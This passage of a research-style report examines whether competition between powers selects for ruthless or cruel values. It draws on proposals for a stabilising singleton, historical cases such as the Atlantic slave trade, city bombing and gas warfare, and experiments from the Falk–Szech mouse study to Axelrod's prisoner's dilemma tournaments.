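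The tax could be small if the handicap were small. Suppose half the world is humane and grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than the ruthless half. A government could close the gap by taxing the ruthless half's wealth at 0.05% a year and giving the money to the humane half.

Individuals acting alone probably wouldn't solve the problem. A million people might all want the distant future to contain happy, playful beings, but each would see that their own contribution made almost no difference, so they might all spend their money on something else. Competitive actors could also use their growing wealth to get laws passed in their favour.

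A single country with such a tax would fall behind its rivals, so Bostrom leaves the job to a singleton, which could be a stable alliance of leading powers or even a moral code so widely shared that people enforced it themselves. Most of his proposed measures protect joy and consciousness, but he also mentions a ban on creating agents with psychopathic tendencies, which would address cruelty more directly.

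Space settlement makes selection harder to end, because a government on Earth can't supervise colonists thousands of light-years away. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on. The singleton could delay settling distant stars until it knew how to do this reliably.

### Other ways to stop the selection

Assadi describes an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is a past example. Early farmers were less well nourished and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farmland supported more people, so farmers tended to win fights over territory.

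A world government could prevent such a future, and so might strong agreements between independent powers or a strong advantage for defence. If at least one of these is necessary, the risk is at least the chance that none of them appears. This is the chance that there is no world government, multiplied by the chance that there are no strong agreements without one, and then by the chance that defence has no strong advantage if both are missing. If each of these chances is 50%, the risk is at least 12.5%. Lowering this minimum to 1% would take about 78% confidence at each step that the safeguard will appear. Assadi doesn't argue for any particular figure, and the calculation leaves aside the chance that humanity dies out first.

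Agreements can last without a government to enforce them. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved to the next one each day, so nobody could keep the best place, and they policed the system themselves.

Powerful states find this harder, partly because an agreement can change who is strong enough to break it. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they divide the disputed land 60–40 instead of fighting. Its new land makes the first country stronger, and it may then demand more.

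Rivals might build machines together to enforce their treaties, but Assadi notes that one side could sabotage them. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write nuclear inspection code that looked innocent but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program could make a detector accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

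If defence were easy enough, powers could ignore their competitors. Some hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers couldn't reach them. A power, whether humane or cruel, could compete hard until it was equally safe and then live as it wanted.

Powers could also agree to divide everything still unclaimed into fixed shares. If each of four powers owned a quarter of the reachable galaxies, the slowest would still get its quarter, so restraint would no longer reduce a power's share. Such a treaty would preserve whatever variety existed at signing, which is a reason to sign early, before selection has removed much of it. Each power would still have to control competition inside its own quarter. The treaty could also ban torture, but enforcing the ban would require an authority able to inspect every power's territory and punish violations,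 and such an authority would be close to a singleton.

### When the singleton wins a race

A singleton might come to power by winning the competition it was supposed to end. Assadi points out that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world's economic output to about 15%. A similar acceleration could take a country that already has 15% to about 95%, and it might then be able to conquer the rest.

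Such a singleton would have the winner's values. Suppose that one of ten powers is ruthless, and that this makes it three times as likely to win as each of the others. The chance of a ruthless singleton is then 25% instead of 10%. Suppose also that 30% of ruthless powers are cruel and only 2% of other powers are, as in the earlier example of values that spread without being useful. The race then raises the chance of a cruel singleton from 4.8% to 9%, even though cruelty itself gives no advantage.

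The race may also change what the competitors value before anyone wins. If it does, Assadi warns, a later opportunity to choose the future may come too late, because people with different values will be making the choice. The first power able to make its values permanent may also be one that never doubted them, since altruists have more reasons to hesitate.

Humane groups could still benefit from a war. Bostrom expects that a conflict over resources would involve shifting alliances rather than a simple fight between the humane and everyone else. If advanced beings could commit permanently to an alliance, each side would have reason to offer humane groups good terms to join. Humane groups on the winning side could then be safe forever, because their partners could not betray them. But he thinks forming the singleton by agreement, without a war, would be much better.

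### One draw or many

Even a singleton that the powers form by agreement brings back the danger of a single ruler. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent global tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a totalitarian world government could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its leaders would never see direct evidence of a better way to live.

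The way the singleton makes decisions determines how much of this danger returns. Suppose ten powers form a union that can act only if at least six agree. If each independently has a 10% chance of being cruel, cruel powers control the union about 0.015% of the time. With the common cause from the earlier example, they control it 5.0% of the time, which is half the risk of a single ruler. In most of the remaining cases, decent members could vote to ban torture everywhere, whereas without a union they might be unable to cross a cruel neighbour's border.

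A union that required all ten members to agree would be even less likely to act cruelly, but one cruel member could then veto a ban on torture. Any voting rule also helps only while the members keep their votes. If one member seized control of the union's army, the world would have a single ruler, with no outside power to resist.

### Whether competition would stay stopped

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel guesses in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that futures without reproductive competition will be unstable. Selection requires only that things reproduce at different rates and that inherited traits affect those rates. If one AI system can copy itself, pass on a stable design and make copies faster than they die, its descendants will multiply exponentially. Even beings with no interest in reproducing will then have to compete with them for resources. Schwitzgebel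 doesn't assume that this competition would be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation and might even favour benevolence.

A singleton would have some time to respond. A lineage that doubled every week would need 40 weeks to grow from one copy to a trillion, and the singleton would control nearly everything at the start. But it would have to keep catching such lineages wherever they appeared. If each year brought a 1 in 10,000 chance of one escaping its control, an escape would be more likely than not within 7,000 years.

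Hanson argues in *On Evolved Values* that the only way to keep our present values from giving way to a desire to reproduce is for a strong government over the whole civilisation to stop evolution or slow it drastically. He expects this to work only until the civilisation meets expansionist aliens. He also worries that a government that prevented change for so long would slowly rot, leaving the civilisation with its old values but less and less influence.

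Permanently ending competition wouldn't necessarily end suffering. Tomasik would be more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition, but he points out that people in it might simulate the evolution of life on Earth, including its misery, or build minds that suffer as they learn.

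## Historical evidence on rival states

No world government has ever stopped states from competing, so history should show what competition does to them. The evidence is clearest for its effect on their size. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) simulated three thousand years of warfare and checked whether large states appeared in the model where and when they did in reality.

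One simulation divides a map of Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres wide. Each farmed square starts as an independent society, which may have "ultrasocial" traits, meaning norms and institutions that help millions of strangers cooperate, such as a professional bureaucracy, formal schooling and a willingness to trust people from other ethnic groups. These traits are hard to maintain, so societies lose them more easily than they gain them, but they also help a society win wars. The winner annexes the loser, which may then take on the winner's traits. The loser is more likely to do so where armies have better military technology, and less likely in the mountains. Chariots and cavalry spread outwards from the Eurasian steppe, so war becomes decisive near the steppe first.

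Turchin and colleagues averaged 20 runs of the model and compared the result with maps of every state larger than about 100,000 square kilometres between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. The model accounted for 65% of the variation in how often each place belonged to a large state. When they left out the spread of military technology, it accounted for only 16%. However, the 7,941 data points are far from independent, since one empire could cover hundreds of map squares.

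In the model, the ability to cooperate spreads, and it can serve a kind state or a cruel one. A bureaucracy can distribute grain or draw up lists of people to deport. The model also treats adaptation and selection as the same, since both leave the same map of empires. When a defeated society takes on the winner's traits, its people may have converted to the winner's religion, which is adaptation, or the winner may have killed them and settled their land, which is selection.

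*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) tested war against other explanations for why societies become more complex, using records of 373 societies in 35 parts of the world. The researchers tried 17 factors in more than 100,000 combinations to see which predicted a society's size, hierarchy and specialisation of government a century later. The spread of iron and cavalry had the strongest support. Other military technology and productive, long-established farming also mattered, but nothing else had a consistent effect.

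Turchin and colleagues also tested human sacrifice, which some scholars think strengthened elites by making their power seem holy and by frightening everyone else. The team found no good evidence that it made societies more complex. But they recorded only whether a society practised it, and sacrifice could have kept a ruling family in power without making the state more complex.

Religion is closer to values than bureaucracy is. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* that war played a major role in the rise of religions concerned with right and wrong. Many such religions teach both kindness to strangers and the punishment of the wicked after death, so war may have spread humane and harsh ideas together. Commenting on Turchin's *Can Math Explain History*, Peter Richerson suggests that peacemaking was as creative as warfare, because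 peacemakers invented the institutions and religions that let people live in peace over a wider area.

Thousands of years of competition have not made the world more violent overall. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites estimates of 277 to 595 violent deaths a year per 100,000 people in early farming societies, compared with 75 in the twentieth century, even with its two world wars. This is hard to square with the idea that competition steadily makes states crueller. (A state may keep the peace among its subjects only so that it can tax them, of course.)

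Neighbouring societies don't always become alike. The peoples beyond Rome's borders, for example, did not become smaller versions of Rome. *Barbarigenesis and the collapse of complex societies* describes how a society beside richer and stronger ones may develop differently because it strikes a different balance between producing wealth and seizing it.

### Regimes that spread in waves

States can also become more alike after one of them wins a contest for power. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues in *Aftershocks* that the sudden rise or fall of a great power sets off a wave of regime change in other countries. Democracy spread after the First World War, fascism in the 1930s, communism after the Second World War, and democracy again after the Soviet collapse.

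Gunitsky describes three ways a rising power's regime can spread to other countries. The power can impose it by force, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe. It can use trade, aid and diplomatic support to make its kind of regime more rewarding. Or other countries can copy the regime because the power's victory seems to prove that its system works.

His earlier article, *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), finds strong statistical support for these effects, even after accounting for domestic conditions and the influence of neighbours. The evidence is thinnest for fascism. *Robustness Checks*, which accompanies the article, tests the effects of American power using about 7,000 observations, but those of Nazi power using only about 520. Countries tended to become less democratic as Nazi Germany's share of world power rose. This effect is statistically significant for changes in power averaged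 over five years, but not for single-year changes.

These waves are the most direct historical evidence that the regimes of separate states are correlated. As an illustration, suppose that one of ten equal states wins a great war, five others copy its regime, and the remaining four choose independently. If each regime has a 10% chance of being cruel, the chance of a cruel majority is also 10%, the same as with a single ruler. With ten independent states, it would be 0.015%. Copying reduces the effective number of actors from ten to 2.5.

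But the waves have gone both toward democracy and away from it, so much depends on who wins. Many of the changes also don't last. Gunitsky compares a democratic wave to a stock market bubble because countries without the conditions for a stable democracy adopt one anyway and later abandon it.

A new regime does not show what people want. Poland had a communist government for more than forty years, but in the partly free election of 1989 the opposition won 99 of the 100 seats in the senate. Voluntary copying is better evidence about values. Waltz expected states to imitate their rivals' practices while keeping their own beliefs, but Gunitsky thinks a regime can become morally appealing simply because it won. If so, a victory by a cruel power could make cruelty look respectable, though it is hard to tell sincere admirers from politicians who want to be on the winning side.

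In *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective*, Gunitsky identifies thirteen democratic waves over more than two centuries and traces some of them to links between countries rather than to great powers. Regimes could therefore remain correlated even if no power dominated.

### Whether democracies win

David Lake found in *Powerful Pacifists* (1992) that democracies had won about four-fifths of their wars since 1816. This is evidence against the idea that competition favours cruel regimes, because dictatorships should then win most of their wars. He argued that democratic governments take less from their citizens for themselves, so their countries grow richer and can put more into defence when they need to. Democracies also tend to form large coalitions against their enemies.

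Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, in *Democracies at War* (2002), estimate that democracies won 76% of their wars, including nearly all the wars they started. They explain this partly by caution, since leaders who fear losing the next election start only the wars they expect to win. They also argue that soldiers from democracies fight with more initiative. Caution would not help a democracy attacked by a ruthless neighbour, and democracies did win a smaller share of the wars in which they were the target, about two-thirds.

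Michael Desch replied in *Democracy and Victory* (2002) that regime type hardly matters, because many winning democracies were stronger than their enemies anyway. In the Second World War, for example, most German soldiers who died were fighting the Soviet Union, so the democracies owed much of their victory to Stalin. In *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009), Alexander Downes added draws to Reiter and Stam's data and separated the states that started a war from those that joined it later, and found that democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win.

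It therefore remains doubtful that democracies have an advantage, but the critics do not claim that dictatorships have one. This counts against the fear that the most oppressive governments will reliably come to dominate the world through war. The winners may still be willing to mistreat other people, however. Britain had one of the more representative governments in eighteenth-century Europe, and its ships carried more slaves across the Atlantic in that century than those of any other country.

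### The Atlantic slave trade

The Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade Database, which historians compiled from the records of about 36,000 voyages, gives an estimate of 12.5 million people taken from Africa between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. It also gives estimates by the flag of the ship.

| Flag | People taken from Africa | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal and Brazil | 5.85 million | 47% |
| Britain | 3.26 million | 26% |
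| France | 1.38 million | 11% |
| Spain and Uruguay | 1.06 million | 8% |
| Netherlands | 0.55 million | 4% |
| United States | 0.31 million | 2% |
| Denmark and the Baltic | 0.11 million | 1% |

About 1.8 million of the enslaved Africans shipped across the Atlantic died at sea. Europe's division into rival powers did not protect them. The trading powers included Catholic and Protestant states, monarchies and republics, and they were often at war with each other. Based on their shares of the trade, they would count as about three equal powers if they had chosen independently, but nearly every power with the ships and colonies to join the trade joined it.

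The main reason was a shared desire for profit. Sugar made fortunes, and planters who bought slaves could undersell anyone who paid wages. Rivalry drew in powers that might have stayed out. The Dutch West India Company seems to have had moral doubts about the trade in the 1620s, but after conquering part of Brazil's sugar coast it began to buy slaves, and in 1637 it captured the Portuguese slaving fort at Elmina. Britain sought a share in peace negotiations, and at Utrecht in 1713 it won a thirty-year contract to supply Spain's colonies with 4,800 slaves a year.

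The slave traders wanted to make money, not to cause suffering, and they lost money when a captive died at sea. They whipped and branded captives deliberately, but did so to control them. In the terms used so far, the slave trade is a case of ruthless and indifferent powers.

The historian David Eltis has argued that enslaving European convicts and prisoners of war would have been cheaper than buying people in Africa, yet no European power did this on any significant scale. If he is right, the rival powers shared a view about whose suffering counted as well as a wish for profit, and they held that view before they began competing for sugar.

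The abolition of the slave trade shows that one strong power can push its rivals towards better conduct. Denmark's ban took effect in 1803, and Britain and the United States passed theirs in 1807. Britain then spent sixty years using treaties, bribes and naval patrols to try to stop other countries from trading slaves. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that the campaign took about 1.8% of Britain's national income a year and about 5,000 British lives. Britain remained the leading naval power throughout, so at least one state could pursue an expensive moral cause without losing its position.

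However, Britain was already the strongest power when it began its campaign against the slave trade, and once it had given up the trade itself, it had a selfish reason to make its competitors do the same. Persuasion alone also worked slowly. About a quarter of all the captives left Africa after 1807, and Brazil did not effectively end its trade until 1850, after British warships had entered its harbours. If Brazil could have kept those ships out, the trade would probably have lasted longer.

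### The bombing of cities

At the start of the Second World War, on 1 September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the European powers not to bomb civilians, a practice he called barbarism. Britain, France and Germany all agreed, as long as their enemies did the same.

Germany was bombing Warsaw heavily by the end of September 1939. On 14 May 1940 it bombed Rotterdam, and the next day the British cabinet allowed raids on industry in the Ruhr. In August, German aircraft hit central London, apparently by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the following night, and in September Hitler turned his bombers on London. The campaign that followed killed more than 40,000 British civilians. By 1945, British and American bombing had killed several hundred thousand Germans, and a single American raid on Tokyo had killed perhaps 100,000 people.

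Richardson's model, in which each side reacts to the other, seems to explain only part of the bombing of cities, though revenge certainly played a role. Air force officers in several countries had argued since the 1920s that bombing cities would break an enemy's will, so the rivals shared this idea before they had anything to avenge. Britain also discovered in 1941 that only about a third of the crews who thought they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. A city was the smallest thing they could reliably hit at night. In February 1942 the air staff told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers.

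A democracy gave that order to inflict suffering deliberately as a means of winning the war, and the suffering ended when the war did. Three years later, when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, British and American aircraft flew in food and coal to the people they had bombed.

There is also some evidence of what ordinary people wanted. In an April 1941 Gallup poll, about three-quarters of people in the rural north of England, which had seen little bombing, wanted reprisals against German civilians, compared with only 45% in heavily bombed central London. One poll can't settle much, but this one does not suggest that people come to want cruelty simply because an enemy has been cruel to them.

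### Gas on the battlefield

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and in 1925 the Geneva Protocol banned its use. Few people expected the ban to hold. Both sides built up large stocks, Britain planned to spray mustard gas on its own beaches if Germany invaded, and Germany invented nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies had. Yet the armies in Europe hardly used gas against each other. (Soviet accounts do describe German troops using it on people sheltering in quarries in Crimea in 1942.)

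Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint on using gas in the Second World War. German experts thought that the Allies had probably discovered nerve agents too, so Germany did not realise how large its advantage was. In 1944 Churchill asked his military advisers to consider gas attacks on Germany, and they advised against them. Jeffrey Legro, in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), adds that armies disliked gas because it did not suit the way they wanted to fight, whereas the Royal Air Force had been preparing for years to bomb an enemy's homeland. This helps explain why restraint held for gas but failed for bombing, although both sides could retaliate with either.

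States that refrained from using gas against each other still used it against people who could not retaliate. Italy had used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used gas in China. Germany murdered more than two million people with gas in its camps, most of them Jews, while its army kept its gas shells in storage. An observer who saw only Germany's conduct at the front would have wrongly concluded that its government had a moral objection to gas.

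### Who committed the worst atrocities

Althaus and co-authors approach values more directly by asking what motivated the worst killings since 1800. They call an actor fanatical if it combines absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means. By their count, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities. The exceptions are the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between great powers, and King Leopold's Congo.

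They also classified the events that each caused more than 500,000 deaths, which killed 253 million people in total. Fanatical actors were responsible for 69% of these deaths and non-fanatical actors for 16%, while about 15% fell into neither group. Totalitarian regimes accounted for 60%, other authoritarian regimes for 30% and democracies for less than 3%.

Althaus and co-authors acknowledge how much these figures depend on judgement. They are not historians, and some of the death tolls are very uncertain. They count the Second World War as three atrocities, though it could be counted as one. Adjusting for world population would probably bring the Napoleonic Wars into the top ten and reduce the number of fanatical entries to seven. They include the famine in Ukraine under Stalin because they think he deliberately worsened it, but leave out the famines of Mao's Great Leap Forward and British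 India because they think those deaths were not intended.

The starting date also matters. They estimate that the Atlantic slave trade and the Arab and Islamic slave trade each killed more than 15 million people, but mostly before 1800. Adding 15 million deaths for each, and 27 million for the Indian famines, all without a fanatical motive, would lower the fanatical share from 69% to about 56%. That would still be a majority, but greed and neglect would look much more dangerous.

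A harder problem is that the definition of fanaticism includes a willingness to use violence, so a regime that commits mass murder is already more likely to qualify. Althaus and co-authors partly answer this by pointing out that the main leaders held these views long before they ruled. Lenin wrote in favour of a war of extermination in 1906, and Hitler published *Mein Kampf* in 1925.

The careers of Lenin and Hitler bear on whether rivalry between states creates cruel values. Both men hated their enemies before they ran a state under threat, but rivalry helped put them in charge. The First World War brought down the tsar and left Germany defeated and resentful, so the same war helped people who were already fanatical take power in both countries. Althaus and co-authors say that competition between individuals or groups was present in essentially all atrocities, which makes it hard to separate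 the effects of fanaticism and rivalry.

The figures also count deaths rather than suffering, because deaths are easier to measure. Althaus and co-authors point out that North Korea has killed "only" a few hundred thousand people in recent decades while keeping most of its 26 million inhabitants in misery. They think torture is probably the most relevant harm for anyone worried about astronomical suffering, but death tolls don't measure it.

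Nor does it show whether the killers wanted their victims to suffer or only wanted them gone. In 1943 Himmler told a meeting of SS officers that they had remained decent while carrying out mass murder, as if it were an unpleasant duty. He had strong reasons to flatter them, and many guards plainly enjoyed tormenting people. But people can commit mass murder because they want to be rid of their victims, and they don't necessarily also want to keep anyone alive in agony forever, which some respondents to the survey on eternal punishment said they wanted.

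### How fanatical regimes compete

Fanatical regimes often make terrible decisions because nobody can safely tell the leaders they are wrong. Mao's agricultural theories led to one of the deadliest famines in history. Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the Nazis rejected "Jewish physics". Althaus and co-authors also mention Islamic State, which wasted resources defending the unimportant town of Dabiq because a prophecy said the final battle would happen there.

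Dogma does less damage when a regime keeps it out of the areas that matter for power. For example, the Nazis built the V-2 rocket and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons. A closed society can also steal technology that it can't invent itself.

Fanatics have trouble keeping allies, since they regard rival fanatics as evil and moderates as weak. Hitler and Stalin managed to cooperate for almost two years, until Hitler attacked the Soviet Union. Talented people also tend to leave fanatical regimes, as many have left Russia since 2022, though a regime can stop them by closing its borders, as North Korea has done.

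Fanatical regimes get their advantages mostly from ruthlessness. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme, and Iran sent child soldiers into human wave attacks. North Korea probably puts about a quarter of its national income into its armed forces and nuclear programme, although many of its people are malnourished. Threats from such a government are easy to believe. Fanatics may also be better at seizing power, because they are loyal to each other and willing to die and to use terror. Most fanatics who have ruled a country took power by coup or revolution.

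The cruellest methods seem to have helped rival states least. Nazi doctors and Japan's Unit 731 carried out experiments that were certain to kill their subjects in agony. Althaus and co-authors conclude that such experiments have so far brought no large advantage, but they worry that exploiting digital minds could change this.

Fanaticism's handicaps seem to outweigh its advantages, but they take longer to have an effect. Terror can win a coup overnight, while bad science and lost allies may take decades to weaken a state. The Nazis held power for 12 years and the Soviet communists for 74, and North Korea's regime has lasted since 1948. Althaus and co-authors therefore expect fanatics to do worse the longer open competition lasts, unless they first gain a technology that could make their rule permanent.

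Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Vietnam, which invaded Cambodia, was itself a communist dictatorship with its own reasons to fight. So a cruel regime may fall to a neighbour that is not especially humane, if that neighbour is able to invade.

### Too few separate histories

Most of these examples come from the same few wars, among powers that fought, armed and imitated one another. Thirty great powers with a correlation of 0.2 between them would count as only about four independent cases. The statistical studies also share data. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of scientific work on historical patterns, lists eight quantitative studies of social complexity, and six of them draw on Seshat, the databank that Turchin and colleagues used in 2022.

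The societies that left good records are also a biased sample. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that societies have often become smaller and simpler, although growth was more common. Societies that disappeared may have been gentler than the ones that replaced them. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had a law against killing. When about 900 Māori invaded in 1835, the Moriori met and chose to offer peace. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest. We know about this because it happened recently, near a British colony. Earlier peoples who made the same choice may have left no trace, so historians could easily underestimate how often ruthless societies won.

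Victories among rival states have rarely been permanent, so history is an uncertain guide to a contest with a permanent winner. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* models Eurasian history as a process in which states grow by conquest until they reach their limits, then break apart in civil war. Whatever values the conquerors held, their rivals and successors soon had another chance to gain power.

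We also have no historical example of a world without rival states to compare with this one. The nearest cases are empires that had beaten every serious competitor within reach, and they were not obviously kinder than states with rivals. Rome had controlled the whole Mediterranean coast for decades when the Colosseum opened in 80 CE, and crowds watched people die there for entertainment.

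## Experiments on competition and moral behaviour

Experimenters can make some people compete and not others, whereas historians can't observe the same century without its rivalries. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked research teams to design online tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to 45 of the designs.

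The teams tested very different things. In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence for each correct answer. In the competitive version, anyone who reported a higher score than a randomly chosen opponent got another 70 pence, so people could win the bonus by lying. In a second design, people did a dull task with sliders, and in the competitive version the best of 25 won £10. Everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. In a third, groups of four turned words into numbers, and in the competitive version they received symbolic medals for their rank. Each person could then pay a small fee to raise or lower the others' earnings, which is a closer measure of cruelty than cheating is.

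On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.085 standard deviations, which is a very small effect. If you picked one competitor and one non-competitor at random, the competitor would behave worse about 52% of the time.

The result also depended heavily on the design. Eight designs gave at least suggestive evidence that competition worsens moral behaviour, and two that it improves it. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten, however many people took part. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly gave no clear evidence of an effect.

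These experiments could in principle show whether competition changes people's values or only their conduct. In 26 of the designs, bad behaviour could help a competitor win, so competition gave people a new reason to behave badly. In the other 19 it couldn't, so any effect would suggest that competing had changed how people felt about others, at least briefly. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the two sets, but they had little statistical power to detect one.

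A small shift can matter at the extremes. Suppose that harshness follows a bell curve and that the harshest 10% of powers are cruel. A shift of 0.085 standard deviations would raise that share to 11.6%, and the chance that at least half of ten independent powers are cruel would double, from 0.16% to 0.32%. If all the powers face the same kind of competition, not knowing which kind also correlates their values. But with a standard deviation of 0.17 between kinds, the correlation is only about 0.03, and ten powers would still count as eight independent ones.

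These numbers shouldn't be taken as estimates for real powers, because the participants competed only briefly, against strangers and for small sums. A government that could lose its territory has far more reason to cheat, and has years to get used to cheating. However, more intense competition may not always make people behave worse. *Psychological constraint on unethical behavior in team-based competition* mentions an experiment in which a medium level of competition was most likely to produce unethical behaviour.

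### The price of a mouse

The best-known experiment in this field, Armin Falk and Nora Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013), found a much larger effect. Participants could save a healthy mouse that its laboratory no longer needed. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, those who decided alone first saw a picture of a mouse and a video of how it would die. Of these 124 people, 46% were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less.

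In the market version, a seller who had a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to split €20. If they agreed, both got money and the mouse died. About 72% of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less. When several buyers and sellers bargained at once, the share was about 76%, and prices also fell steeply. According to the abstract, quoted in Improbable Research's *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market* (2013), choices about morally neutral goods did not show the same pattern.

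The market seems to have swayed few people who objected to killing a mouse at any price. *Markets Tempt*, a short commentary, quotes figures showing that 27% of those who decided alone refused even €50, while 22% of traders in the two-person market and 24% in the larger one never traded. So the market may mostly have lowered the price that everyone else would accept. The experiment measures indifference rather than cruelty, because nobody gained from the mouse's suffering itself.

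Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, called the conclusion that markets erode moral values unfounded and argued for the opposite interpretation of the results. The comparison is also problematic because the traders bargained repeatedly, while the people who decided alone chose only once. Economists who later repeated the experiment found a similar pattern, but they also found it among people who chose repeatedly without a market, perhaps because people get used to the idea of killing a mouse.

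This matters less to a forecaster than to an economist. Rival powers also face the same temptations repeatedly, so habituation could make them harsher even if rivalry had no effect. But a world government would face repeated temptations too, so habituation is no reason to prefer it to rival powers.

### Teams against teams

Powers are groups, and people may treat outsiders differently when their own group is competing. Darwin suggested that conflict between tribes favoured courage and loyalty within them. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* tested a modest version of this idea with a game in which people can contribute to a common fund or keep their money and still benefit from everyone else's contributions. Competition between groups increased contributions. It also made people angrier at members who didn't contribute and guiltier when they didn't contribute themselves.

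Rivalry can therefore make people more cooperative and more willing to punish at the same time. Klaus Abbink and colleagues studied the punishment in *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (2010). Teams of four competed for a prize, and the more a team's members spent, the more likely it was to win. One team's gain was the other's loss, so all the spending was wasted for the two teams combined. Late in the experiment, losses were 257% of what they would have been if everyone had maximised their own earnings. When members could pay to punish their teammates, losses rose to 869% of that level.

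A pair of teams that could discipline their own members did far more damage to each other and themselves than a pair that couldn't. A power that punishes its own moderates might do the same. But the players wanted the prize and could win it only by making the other team lose, so the experiment can't show whether anyone enjoyed the other team's losses.

Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv separated the motive to help one's own group from the motive to hurt a rival group in *In-Group Love and Out-Group Hate* (2008). They put people into teams of three and gave each person ten tokens, worth two units of money each if kept. A token paid into one pool gave each member of the team one unit, including the payer. A token paid into a second pool did the same but also took one unit from each member of the rival team, so people who were already helping their own team could hurt the rivals at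 no extra cost.

When people could give tokens to either a harmless pool or a harmful one, they put nearly all the tokens they gave up into the harmless pool. Letting teammates talk beforehand increased what they gave to that pool without making them more aggressive. When only the harmful pool was available, people did contribute to it. Most people seemed willing to hurt outsiders to help their own team but saw no point in it otherwise, which in this report's terms makes them a little ruthless but hardly cruel.

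The teams in that experiment had no history and no reason to hate each other, but the psychologist Muzafer Sherif studied groups that developed some of both. In 1954 he and his colleagues took 22 boys to a summer camp in Oklahoma and let them form two groups, which then competed for medals and pocket knives. The groups raided each other's cabins and burned each other's flags. When the staff asked the boys to name their friends, only about 7% of those they named were from the other group.

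The staff then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a failure of the water supply. Sherif and his colleagues report in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (1961) that afterwards 36% of the friends chosen by one group, and 23% of those chosen by the other, were in the rival group. This is better evidence about attitudes than most laboratory games provide, and the attitudes changed back within days once the boys needed each other. However, the staff had encouraged the hostility, and a similar camp the year before had failed to produce it.

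### Tit for Tat and its rivals

None of these experiments lasted long enough for ruthless teams to grow at the expense of the others. In computer simulations, strategies can compete for as many rounds as the programmer likes, and the successful ones can multiply. The most famous simulations began as tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

Axelrod held tournaments between programs that played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, two programs choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Fourteen experts entered the first tournament. The winner was the simplest program, Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then does whatever its opponent did in the previous one. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*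 (Axelrod, 1980) reports that Tit for Tat also won a second tournament, whose 62 entrants had been able to study the first.

In a match of 200 rounds, two Tit for Tat programs cooperate throughout and score 600 each. Against a program that always defects, Tit for Tat loses the first round and ties the rest, so it scores 199 and its opponent 204. Two programs that always defect score 200 each. Tit for Tat therefore scores higher on average than constant defection if more than about one opponent in 400 plays Tit for Tat and the rest always defect.

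Whether Tit for Tat does better than constant defection depends heavily on the length of the match. With three rounds, it does better only if more than a third of opponents also play Tit for Tat. With two rounds, it never does. A race to build a technology that could disarm every rival is more like a short match, because there might be no more rounds after the first betrayal.

Axelrod also simulated what would happen if programs multiplied in proportion to their scores. One program, Harrington, did well at first by exploiting weaker ones. As those died out, it had none left to exploit, and eventually it died out too. Here too, the advantage of ruthlessness shrank as the competition went on, whereas the growth calculation behind selection uses a constant advantage.

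Some of Tit for Tat's success was luck. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving programs working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the time, and a more elaborate variant of it by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Knight and colleagues also conclude that the original field was especially favourable to Tit for Tat.

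Tit for Tat does worse against other opponents. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, which Tit for Tat never won. *A new preprint* (2025), a blog post about the revived tournament, describes an even larger contest in which the best of the original entries came 16th. Nearly all the top 15 had learned to play by trial and error. The post's advice includes being a little envious, and being nice when matches are long or mistakes are rare.

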